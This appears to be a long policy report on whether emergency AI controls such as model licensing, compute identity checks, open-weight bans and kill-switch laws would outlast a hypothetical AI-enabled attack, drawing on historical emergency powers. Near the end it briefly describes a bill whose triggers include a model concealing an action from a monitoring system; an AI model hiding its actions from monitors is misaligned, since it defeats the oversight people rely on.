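Secrecy inside the companies could also hide a good deal. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside sees them, and worry that power could build up there undetected. They add that many of the same concerns would apply if a government took over the companies.

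But secrets leak, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records two years after Snowden revealed it. VandeHei has already reported that the administration pulled back several unreleased models. AI companies employ thousands of people who often change jobs, so they may be worse at keeping secrets than an intelligence agency. Secrecy probably delays the end of a control, perhaps by many years, without making it permanent.

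Courts could act sooner, but only if someone sues. Heath argues in Just Security that they would quickly block mandatory licensing that lacked a plausible basis in statute. But OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in response to a request, which gives a judge much less to strike down than an order would. After a disaster, Congress could also pass a statute authorizing licensing. Courts therefore seem more likely to stop a president's improvised ban, or a limit on publishing models, than to end a licensing system that Congress has approved.

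### Which companies gain from control?

Companies with licences may come to defend licensing, because it keeps rivals out. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the large developers invited to the White House had agreed to the review framework, while much of the industry still didn't know who would count as a "trusted partner" with early access to the best models. Early access could be worth a lot of money to a security company or a bank, so the scheme may also gain supporters outside the AI industry.

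A licensing law could also include a provision that AI companies want to keep. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft from Senate negotiators would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A company that dislikes the blocking power might still oppose repeal if repeal meant dealing with fifty sets of state rules.

So far, developers have mostly pushed for less control. A rejected May draft of the June order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30. OpenAI said that the arrangement for GPT-5.6 should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). A large developer loses sales to existing rivals when its models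 are delayed, which is a more immediate problem than competition from newcomers. A licence might protect it from newcomers, but few of them can afford to train a frontier model anyway.

AI's commercial value also helps to explain why the government found it hard to leave Fable switched off. RANE warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and shift sales to Chinese competitors. Such commercial pressure seems strong enough to end a ban on a popular product within weeks. It has been much less effective against the review itself, which developers shortened but could not prevent. After a disaster they would have even less chance of preventing it, and they might prefer a predictable licence to the risk of another sudden ban.

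### Chips and moving thresholds

A government can't easily control software, but AI also needs computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that advanced chips are much easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and deny to particular buyers, and a few companies dominate key steps in making them. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A government could keep a register of who owns the chips or require cloud companies to report large training runs.

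If this works, AI hardware would be more like enriched uranium, which governments still control, than encryption software, which they failed to control. But Sastry and colleagues also note that some dangerous specialised models need little computing power, that buyers have strong incentives to evade the rules, and that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

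Better algorithms can quickly make a fixed computing threshold obsolete. Biden's 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that once needed 10^26 operations with an eighth as many, and the rule would not apply.

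Legislators may decide that a rule that no longer catches dangerous models isn't worth keeping, which would weaken the ratchet. But they could instead lower the threshold to an eighth of its old level, so that the rule covers many smaller developers whom nobody had in mind after the attack. Keeping the rule effective would then expand the state's power. The June order avoids a fixed number, because officials have to maintain the benchmark and can move the threshold whenever models improve. Rapid change is therefore likely to end a rule only if updating it requires a new vote.

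### Features that make a power last

The historical cases suggest five features that make an emergency power more likely to last:

- **The threat seems to continue.** This helped to preserve Israel's emergency regulations and the American pipeline directives.
- **A permanent agency with its own budget runs it.** Railway and nuclear regulators kept their powers for decades, while the wartime price office closed despite its huge staff.
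- **Organised groups benefit from it.** Price controls and encryption controls had organised industries against them, and both ended.
- **Its costs are hard to see.** Tax withholding lasted partly because workers never held the money, while British drivers noticed when a constable asked for their identity card.
- **It has no expiry date.** The Espionage Act's provisions on secrets never had one.

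There are exceptions to all of these. The forgotten banking emergency of 1933 stayed in force though hardly anyone benefited from it, and Congress kept renewing Section 702 despite its expiry dates. Hidden costs and a continuing threat seem to be the most reliable signs. The list will naturally fit the cases it came from, so a fair test would apply it to other emergencies.

### Five possible measures after the attack

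After the attack in the scenario, a government might impose identity checks, which would require cloud companies to verify who is renting large amounts of computing power. It might classify research, making some AI findings secret by law, as the United States did with nuclear physics. It might also take the most capable models into state custody, holding their parameters itself and deciding who could use them.

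The ratings below are this report's own inferences from the historical cases and from American politics in late 2026. Each assumes the government has adopted the measure and no second attack follows. "High" means at least a two-in-three chance that most of the measure is still in force ten years later, and "low" means at most a one-in-three chance.

| Measure | Continuing threat | Agency with its own budget | Organised beneficiaries | Hidden costs | No expiry date | Chance of lasting |
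|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to train frontier models | Yes | Probably | Some large developers | Partly | Probably | High |
| Identity checks on buyers of computing power | Yes | Little needed | Few | Yes | Probably | High |
| Ban on new open-weight releases | Yes, but the ban does little about it | No | Sellers of closed models | No | Doubtful | Low |
| Classified research | Yes | Yes, existing security agencies | Contractors with clearances | Yes | Probably | High |
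| State custody of model parameters | Yes | A large one would be needed | Few | No | Doubtful | Low |

Licences rate high because the companies would do most of the work and few other people would notice. The government already has part of what it would need to run them. Olaizola Rosenblat describes the classified benchmark as scaffolding for a mandatory system, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the June order "builds significant institutional architecture". It is less clear which agency would be in charge. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) points out that Trump announced the force without saying what powers it would have. The high rating would be wrong if licences delayed American models for months while foreign competitors took their customers, or if training became so cheap that thousands of small businesses needed a licence and organised against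 it.

A licensing requirement could also last without being much of a ratchet. Suppose Congress had a 60 per cent chance of requiring licences within ten years without the attack, and the attack raises the chance that they are in force by then to 90 per cent. The attack then accounts for only 30 of those 90 percentage points. State custody, by contrast, would probably not happen without a disaster, so almost any that remained would count as a ratchet.

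Identity checks are like tax withholding in that private companies do the work and most people barely notice. The main threat to them is a scandal. If a leak showed that officials were using the customer records for ordinary policing, Congress might cut the checks back, as it did with phone records. The checks would also be less useful if many customers moved to foreign cloud companies.

Classified research has the longest precedent, since the rule classifying nuclear data from the moment of its creation is 80 years old. The legal power to classify AI research would probably last even if officials declassified much of the research. But AI researchers work in many countries, and secrecy would become pointless if foreign teams kept publishing the same results. A court could also end the restriction by ruling that it violates free speech.

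A ban on open-weight releases is unlikely to last, because it would have organised opponents and do nothing about foreign models. It would be more likely to last after a biological attack, because old copies would stay dangerous for longer. It would also be more useful if China agreed to a similar ban, or if chips could block unapproved models from running. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing rules remotely through hardware, although some ideas for controlling computing power still need basic research.

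State custody rates low because governments have usually found it expensive and unpopular to run an industry, and because the companies would want their models back. But this rating is the least certain. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign states without government help, which would give officials a lasting reason to keep custody. The models might also be far more valuable to the government than the telephones it took over in 1918, which lost money. Forethought warns that a few officials with exclusive access to very advanced AI could use it to increase their own power. Such officials would be reluctant to give up that access.

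The low rating would be hardest to defend if the government trained its own models because, as with nuclear reactors, there would be no former owners to demand them back. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at every mental task.

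## When would lasting control of AI be justified?

How long a power lasts is a poor guide to whether it was justified. The American government has tried to keep the details of the hydrogen bomb secret for more than seventy years, and few people object. It held Japanese Americans in camps for about four years and later apologised. The secrecy is a much bigger ratchet by retention share, even though the camps were the worse abuse.

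So whether a power lasts after the crisis is a separate question from whether it overreaches, meaning that it takes more from people than the danger warrants. After an attack like the one in the scenario, licences for frontier models and identity checks on buyers of computing power would probably both last. If the attack revealed a lasting danger, keeping them may be the correct response, as Posner and Vermeule argue about retained powers in general.

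### A test for powers that outlive a crisis

A power that has outlived its crisis is probably justified if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

- Is the danger still present?
- Does the measure reduce it?
- Would a legislature adopt the measure today, with no emergency behind it?

Officials will nearly always say that the danger is still present. Mamulashvili, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, writes that temporary measures almost never disappear when no clear moment feels like "after". Past emergency measures have ended more often than that suggests, but she is right that they are hard to end without such a moment. The danger used to justify control therefore has to be specific enough for people to tell when it has ended. For example, engineers can check whether banks still run the software that the attackers broke into, while officials could go on saying "AI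 is dangerous" indefinitely.

A measure can also fail to address a real danger. The background checks that followed the anthrax letters would probably not have stopped the man the FBI blamed. In the scenario, the attackers used stolen accounts and an open-weight model. Requiring a licence to train new models would do little about either, while better identity checks would make stolen accounts harder to use.

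Asking whether legislators would approve the power in a fresh vote is meant to remove the effect of inertia. They may use everything the disaster taught them, but they may not treat the power's existence as a reason to keep it. France's parliament held something close to such a vote in 2021, when it made four milder emergency powers permanent. Congress has never held one on the American pipeline directives.

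A real vote is an imperfect guide, though. In a system with many vetoes, a bill can fail even if most legislators want some version of it. When Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026 amid a dispute over warrants, a majority may still have thought the power useful. And even when a power wins a vote, courts still need to protect individual rights, because the burden may fall on a minority.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, offer a different test for measures that a government has yet to adopt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say an intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. An intervention needs a stronger justification if it has more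 of these features, or if something less restrictive would work.

AI controls would rate differently on this scale after a disaster. The objection that the harm is only predicted would weaken, just when officials most want to act. But a licence would still restrict AI companies for what hackers did, and an emergency order would still bypass Congress. A later vote in calm conditions would resolve the objection about process, but not the objection that the burden falls on AI companies.

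### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to think that very strong and lasting power might be necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it, and nobody can put a ball back. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

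Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no authority can reliably solve the most serious problems between states. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Threats of punishment won't deter them, and if each could destroy a city, a few hundred would be enough to devastate civilisation.

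To survive such an invention, states would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone was still preparing it. Bostrom imagines a tag that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. If the tag cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question and gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He warns that a surveillance system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

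Bostrom argues that a reliable surveillance system takes years to build, but the warning before a catastrophe might be only hours or days. He suggests that a careful system begun in calm times, which several independent parties would have to approve before anyone could use it, might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse system that a government would start in a crisis. This works only if the early system replaces the later one. If Gross is right about how exceptional measures come to seem normal, frightened officials might instead add to the early system.

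Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, regard the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign yet that uncritically embracing security thinking may lead to "pervasive planetary surveillance". That phrase fairly describes the neck tags, but it is less fair to Bostrom's more modest suggestions, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers.

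The hypothesis also gives less support to controls after the scenario's attack than its tone suggests. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (over 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. A week without banks and power falls far short of either threshold. His argument would apply much better if investigators found that the next generation of models could help a handful of people start a deadly pandemic.

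Bostrom has since become more hopeful about AI. In 2025 he told the magazine New Humanist that artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities, is "the big unlock" on the way to a great future. The magazine attributes his optimism to society now paying more attention to the risks.

### Restrict the models or strengthen the targets?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a rule for any technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. If it helps defenders more than attackers, it should spread freely. If it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic, governments should limit its spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the case for limits as debatable if the harm would stay local.

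Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI often favours attackers. An engineered virus could spread long before anyone developed a treatment. Operators of power and water systems may leave software flaws unfixed for years, because the systems have to run without interruption or the company that wrote the software has closed. They therefore want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, to test AI companies' safeguards, and to agree that nobody may release the parameters of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

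But they doubt that licensing suits AI developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would rather make developers partly liable when someone uses their models to cause great harm. They also reject a government project to monopolise advanced AI, because they expect it would provoke China into sabotage. So some of the best-known advocates of restriction would probably oppose both state custody of the best models and licences to train new ones.

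Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments can limit the spread of AI for long. They say the core methods for building it are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. A government that kept trying would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to closed ones. Since AI won't be the last powerful digital technology, they fear the result would look like "a permanent expansion of government powers".

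They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack and recover from it, which they had already recommended as the main approach to catastrophic risks in an earlier essay for the same institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. For cyberattacks, this means using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, and paying people who report flaws. Automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and because the tools were freely available, they became a standard part of defence. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. (These are lasting controls too, though they fall on laboratories and suppliers instead of AI companies.)

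Much of this disagreement depends on what defenders could do with a few months' delay. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asks how much of the most important software people could fix during months of private access to a model like Mythos, and what they would never fix. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If engineers can repair the worst flaws in that time, a short restriction achieves a lot and a longer one adds little. If the repairs take years, even a long restriction would fail, because open models would catch up before the repairs were finished.

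However, a delay is temporary only for the model the government is holding back. A government that wants to delay every new model for a few months needs a permanent power to do so. That power might well pass the three-part test, since each model brings new dangers and defenders can use the time. Legislators should still treat it as permanent when they vote on it, even if no company ever waits more than a few months.

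Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is difficult to achieve, because many agencies, companies and local governments have to cooperate and spend money on it. By contrast, a president can restrict an AI company with one order. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. A government could neglect its defences, suffer an attack, and then truthfully say that the country is too vulnerable to do without controls on AI, even though a less restrictive remedy, better defences, had been available all along.

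### Who would hold the power?

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, is more concerned with who controls AI than with how fast it spreads. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with AI companies about taking shares. Thierer argues that officials who part-own AI systems will have to decide which companies deserve support and which uses of AI are acceptable, and that competition would then no longer test which ideas work.

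His argument is strongest against state custody of models. It is much weaker against identity checks or a duty to report attacks, which leave companies in private hands. Thierer says generally applicable regulations and broad taxes are more sensible ways to deal with concerns about AI, and he links to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for such ideas. Sanders's proposal also shows that public ownership could arrive without any disaster, in which case researchers shouldn't count it as part of a ratchet.

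Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge University, worries about how governments react during a disaster, which he calls the "stomp reflex". CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice from his research centre about a radio interview, describes the concern during the COVID-19 pandemic that governments might abuse emergency powers and that strict rules might quickly become normal. Kemp widens the argument in his more recent book, *Goliath's Curse*. According to El Podcast, his work examines how surveillance, arms races and concentrated wealth erode democracy and make global catastrophe more likely. On this view, stronger state control could add to the danger it is meant to reduce.

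In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) give a similar warning to researchers who study human extinction. They argue that the field's methods may even increase harm, and that it needs to account for the dangers of exceptional actions taken to prevent a catastrophe. They say the dominant approach may be especially "vulnerable to securitisation and misuse". They want the field to become more diverse and its policy recommendations more democratic.

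Kemp's warning has some statistical support. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that rights suffered seriously after natural disasters in autocracies, so the risk of abuse depends a good deal on which government holds the power. But the warning is more convincing about overreach than about persistence, because most COVID-19 measures in Britain ended within about two years. For example, a government could misuse its access to AI companies' records for six months and then give up the access entirely, leaving a retention share of zero.

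### Two things that are hard to undo

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe published model parameters as "irreversibly proliferated". A government that controls AI may also be hard to remove, because officials may be able to stop opponents from repealing the control even though the law allows it, for instance by monitoring critics or keeping the best models for themselves. According to New Humanist, a 2024 proposal for governing AI computing power included a warning that such controls could "entrench authoritarian regimes".

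Releasing a model cannot be undone, but the harm may fade with time. State control is much less certain to become entrenched, since democracies have ended many of their emergency powers, but its harm could grow as the controller becomes better at resisting removal. An American licensing office is also very different from Bostrom's captured world government. It would be careless to assume that every AI regulator could become tyrannical or that every open-weight model could cause a catastrophe.

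People often defend restriction as the cautious choice because a government can permit a release later but can't undo one. That is a good argument if the government will lift the restriction once the reason for it has gone. The argument weakens as the retention share rises, because the restriction may be almost as permanent as the release.

Each of these outcomes can also help cause the other. If wide access to AI leads to a disaster, people will demand central control. Bostrom thinks that if bombs destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. An attack on banks would produce a similar but milder reaction.

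Fear of central control can speed up open release. Howard Morland, who wrote the hydrogen bomb article for *The Progressive*, objected to secrecy because he thought it helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that some employees of AI companies might release model parameters because they believe in unrestricted access to technology.

Other countries have similar reasons to prefer open models. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos, Prakash (2026) argued in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* that relying on proprietary models for national security was an unacceptable risk for India, which might be safer with more open-source resources. ORF Middle East advises medium-sized powers to plan "exit options" and notes that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business uses and cost a fraction of what American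 models do. Developers have more reason to release open models when more customers want them.

Release is especially hard to prevent because it takes only one developer. Bostrom points out that when many people can each act alone, the chance that at least one will do so approaches certainty as their number grows. If n developers each have an independent chance p of releasing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 20 developers and a 5 per cent chance each, that is 64 per cent. If fear of a coming ban raises each developer's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one release rises to 88 per cent.

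### The expected cost of acting and of not acting

In an invented example, a government has just suffered an AI-enabled attack. Without new controls, there is a 10 per cent chance of a second attack during the emergency, which would do 100 units of harm. Controls would reduce the chance to 4 per cent but do 1 unit of harm during the emergency. They would do another 20 units if all of them remained afterwards, or 20r if only a share r remained.

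Expected cost without controls = 0.10 × 100 = 10

Expected cost with controls = 0.04 × 100 + 1 + 20r = 5 + 20r

The controls are worth having if the retention share is below 25 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Cost without controls | Cost with controls | Controls are better if the retention share is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 5 + 20r | Below 25% |
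| Second attack twice as likely (20%, or 8% with controls) | 20 | 9 + 20r | Below 55% |
| Retained controls do 4 units of harm | 10 | 5 + 4r | Anything up to 100% |
| Retained controls do 100 units of harm | 10 | 5 + 100r | Below 5% |
| Fear of control speeds up open release, so the chance falls only to 7% | 10 | 8 + 20r | Below 10% |

The 20 units could be a steady loss, or they could represent a 2 per cent chance that someone uses the retained controls to entrench themselves and does 1,000 units of harm. A small chance of a very bad government can therefore matter as much as a large chance of another attack. For the same reason, a small chance of a very bad attack can justify a lot of control. People who think that no one should gamble with irreversible outcomes will object to averaging them like this, but their objection applies to the risk of attack as well as the risk of entrenchment.

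Many disagreements in this debate are about different numbers in the calculation. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns how likely and how destructive an attack could become. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect restrictions to reduce the risk considerably, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect a small, brief reduction and would rather lower the risk by strengthening the targets. Thierer and Kemp worry mostly about the harm that government power can do. None of them estimates the retention share, though changing it can reverse the answer in most rows of the table.

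The example assumes that any controls remaining after the emergency are harmful, but they may not be. If the danger continues and the controls still reduce it, they might prevent more harm than they cause. In that case, the 20 units would be a net benefit, and a high retention share would be desirable. The three-part test helps establish whether the remaining controls are harmful or beneficial, but nobody can answer its questions reliably in the week after an attack.

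## Can emergency powers over AI be made to expire?

If a legislature can't yet tell which controls are worth keeping, it could adopt them immediately and arrange to decide again when people are calmer. Governments have tried this in several ways, with mixed results.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause moves the burden of winning a vote from a power's opponents to its supporters. The Patriot Act is the best-known American test. According to Vermeule, House Republicans kept sunset clauses in the act despite vehement objections from the president's negotiators. Sixteen provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended them, then made 14 permanent with slight changes and gave the other two a new end date. Those two finally lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the act passed. But the deadline also gave sceptics leverage. The renewal law required audits of the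 FBI's demands for private records, and in 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that agents had broken the rules and that the bureau had under-reported the demands to Congress.

Britain's record is just as uneven. Parliament passed a temporary terrorism law within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, renewed or re-enacted it for a quarter of a century, and then replaced it with a permanent one. In 2005 Tony Blair's government asked for power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. Parliament allowed 28 days and required yearly renewal. In January 2011 a new government let the 28-day limit lapse, and the limit returned to 14 days. Ministers gave up little, because the police had not held anyone for more than 14 days since 2007.

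Renewal votes often involve little scrutiny. In September 2020 the House of Commons debated Britain's temporary COVID-19 powers for about 90 minutes and extended them by 330 votes to 24. Members had to keep or reject the powers as a block, so anyone who objected to one had to vote against them all. Most of the powers ended within two years through ministers' decisions or the final expiry date of the act that created them, and none ended because of a renewal vote.

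Thirty-six American states passed laws, the first in 1976, under which government agencies would close on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. By 1990 about a third of those states had repealed or suspended their laws, largely because the reviews before renewal took a lot of time and few important agencies closed.

### Making each renewal harder

After September 11, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of expiry. As he explained in The American Prospect, a president acting alone could declare an emergency for only a week or two. A majority of both houses of Congress could then continue it for two months. The next two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. Ackerman calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator" and says he is not committed to the exact numbers.

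After about six months, 21 of the 100 senators could end an emergency, whereas overriding a president's veto now takes 67.

French votes after the November 2015 attacks allow a rough test. The lower house first extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, which would have passed at any stage of the escalator. By May 2016, when Ackerman's schedule would have required 80 per cent, the vote was 46 to 20, or 70 per cent. The emergency would have ended two months before the attack in Nice, after which deputies voted 489 to 26 for another extension. So the escalator might have produced two short emergencies instead of one long one. (Most deputies stayed away in May, and a stricter rule would probably have brought more of the government's supporters to the chamber.)

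South Africa's constitution has a milder version. Parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but later extensions need 60 per cent. When COVID-19 arrived, the government avoided this rule by declaring a state of disaster under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it month by month without a vote, and it lasted two years. A strict rule for one kind of emergency is of little use if officials can get similar powers under a looser law.

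Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object more fundamentally that Ackerman leaves the content of the emergency powers vague and would set aside much of ordinary constitutional law for as long as an emergency lasts. Ackerman hopes that keeping the emergency separate from ordinary law will stop its abuses from becoming precedents. Tribe and Gudridge doubt that a country can forget those abuses so easily, and think the memory of how it once justified a wrong is useful to constitutional law. They also question whether a statute can fix voting rules for Congress. Even if it can, a later Congress could repeal the escalator by ordinary law, and might do so after a second attack.

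### What Congress lost in 1983

A legislative veto lets a legislature cancel an executive action by a vote, without the executive's consent. The Supreme Court took this power from Congress in *INS v. Chadha*, ruling that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

The ruling mattered in 2019, when the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end Trump's border emergency. Under the 1976 act as Congress originally wrote it, those votes would have ended it. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and he vetoed a second one that autumn.

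In most other years the ruling made less difference, because Congress wasn't trying to end emergencies. It ended none between 1976 and 1983, when it still had the veto. The act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, and for its first forty years Congress ignored this. In March 2025 the House majority went further to avoid a vote on the emergency behind new tariffs. It passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days, so the deadline for a vote never arrived. In Britain, which has no equivalent of *Chadha*, either house of Parliament can annul many ministerial regulations by a simple vote, but the Commons last did so in 1979.

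*Chadha* does not affect expiry dates, because renewing a power means passing an ordinary law. American legislators who want the effect of a legislative veto can therefore set a short expiry date instead.

### Separate hands

In the Roman Republic, the person who declared an emergency could not be the one who used the emergency powers. In a crisis the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator for at most six months. The consul who made the choice could not pick himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none overstayed. (Sulla and Caesar later took the title without the time limit.) Most modern leaders, by contrast, can declare an emergency and then use the powers themselves.

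Independent inspectors can find out whether a secret power works, which courts and voters usually can't. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress stopped the collection the next year. But the report came after Edward Snowden had leaked the program's existence. Inspectors also depend on the government they inspect. In January 2025 Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it with too few members to do most of its work.

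Compulsory publication would also help outsiders judge a power, but exceptions for secrecy can defeat it. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, before Parliament in 2026, would let ministers give companies secret national security directions. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026) records opposition member Ben Spencer saying that a minister had assured him some part of Parliament would be able to examine even redacted directions. He said a letter nine days later described publication only as the government's "default position".

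When a law expires, the data officials collected under it can remain. Britain avoided this problem when it abandoned a newer identity card scheme in 2010. The repealing act required the government to destroy the register behind the cards, and in February 2011 a minister helped shred the hard drives. In Singapore, the government promised that data from a COVID-19 contact-tracing app would be used only to trace infections, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could use it in criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament restricted that use to serious crimes.

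### Too little power, and too much approval

All these devices guard against a frightened legislature granting too much power. Vermeule argues that it may just as easily grant too little, because a government's opponents can exploit fear, urgency and calls for unity as well as its supporters can. In the three laws he examined, the executive received substantially less than it had requested. Three days after September 11, Congress refused to authorise force against any future "terrorism or aggression" and limited the authorisation to those behind the attacks and anyone who harboured them. The Bush administration then asked for power to detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review, and Congress allowed seven days, with review. The third case is Blair's 90-day proposal.

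These cases disprove the claim that legislatures give leaders whatever they demand. They do not show that the grants were too small, since, as Vermeule acknowledges, governments often ask for more than they expect to get. But his warning applies to strict expiry rules. If engineers needed nine months to repair the software that attackers had exploited, under the escalator 21 senators could end the controls before the work was finished, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. A cloud company might also refuse to build a proper system for checking customers' identities if the duty could lapse in two months.

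Another objection is that repeated renewal makes an extraordinary power look legitimate. Israel's state of emergency expires after at most a year, but parliament can renew it by a simple majority and has kept doing so. Each vote lets ministers say that elected representatives have just approved the power, and judges tend to defer more when a legislature has agreed. This is a real danger where renewal is a formality. But the forgotten American banking emergency of 1933 needed no renewal votes, and nobody had to defend it for decades. A renewal vote seems worth holding if members can reject one power without losing the others and if, before voting, they have evidence of how officials used each one.

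### Four questions for an AI law

Earlier emergencies mostly concerned people, property and information. An AI model is also a tool the government may want for itself, so a law that lets officials stop a model needs limits that a curfew doesn't.

**What facts start and end the power?** Hastings-Woodhouse proposes clear risk thresholds at which a centralised project to build very advanced AI would have to halt, and would let technical staff as well as leaders start an emergency pause. An emergency law also needs a threshold for letting work resume. After the scenario's attack, for example, a restriction might end when 95 per cent of affected banks and power companies had installed repaired software, or after 90 days, whichever came first.

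Like Anthropic's draft, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes numerical triggers. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security act if a model's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But the department could also act if a model concealed an action from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Neither of these triggers requires any harm, so officials would face very little restraint from the numerical thresholds. The word "unintended" might even cover the scenario, since no AI company intends its model to help rob a bank, though a court would have to decide.

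The government can switch off an AI service without a copy of the model, so the power to stop a model need not include the power to own or use it. The bill mostly keeps these powers separate. It would let the department order a proportionate shutdown but not take ownership of the model. The same department would decide that an incident had happened, issue the order and hear the first appeal. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, but the text gives its customers no such right, even if they were using the model to repair a power grid.

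**What may security agencies do with a model they hold?** After a shutdown order, the company would have to preserve the model's parameters and the records of how it had run. The department could inspect its premises and demand documents. The bill does not authorise officials to run the preserved model, but it does not forbid them to run it or to pass what they obtain to an intelligence agency. An agency that advises on whether a model is too dangerous for the public has a conflict of interest if it can keep using the model for its own hacking. Secret hacking tools can also leak, as in 2017, when other attackers obtained a tool that the National Security Agency had built to exploit a Windows flaw it had kept secret, and used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A better rule would leave the model with its developer or a court-appointed custodian, let investigators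 use it only to understand the attack, and log every use.

The bill would make the power permanent. Each shutdown order would last until someone lifted it, and the preserved records would have no deletion date. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so, and it exempts companies' confidential information from freedom of information laws.

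A British proposal requires more publication but sets weaker limits. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) is an amendment to the cyber security bill proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and 11 colleagues from several parties. It would let a minister shut down AI systems or whole data centres, and it clearly covers deliberate misuse. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel the measures and order compensation. But regulations could also let the minister take "any other action necessary" to control the risk, which might include seizing a model. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and secure communication channels, and the amendment has no plan for removing them. Leaving a shutdown switch in place would be fairly harmless, unlike keeping a permanent feed of users' conversations.

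| Proposal | Measurable trigger | Stopping kept apart from owning or using | Limits on agencies' use of models | Expiry of power and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Partly | Mostly | None | None |
| Sobel's amendment | No numbers | Weakly | None | None |
| California recommendations | None announced | Not announced | Not announced | None announced |
| SAFE AI Act outline | None announced | Not announced | Not announced | None announced |
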